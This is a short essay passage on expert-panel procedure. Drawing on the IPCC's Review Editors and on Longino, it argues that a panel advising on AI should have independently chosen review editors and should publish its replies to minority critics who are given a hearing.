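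The IPCC's Review Editors can insist that authors deal properly with an objection even when the person who raised it has no seat on the panel. Review editors would be more useful to an AI panel if someone other than the chair chose them.

For a view with little support, a hearing before drafting and a published reply from the panel offer most of what Longino asks for, with far fewer drawbacks than a seat on the panel. Some critics will refuse a hearing because they want the status of membership, and the panel can fairly say so. But the panel has to publish its reply, because a critic who testifies and then finds no trace of her argument in the report has good reason to think nobody listened.
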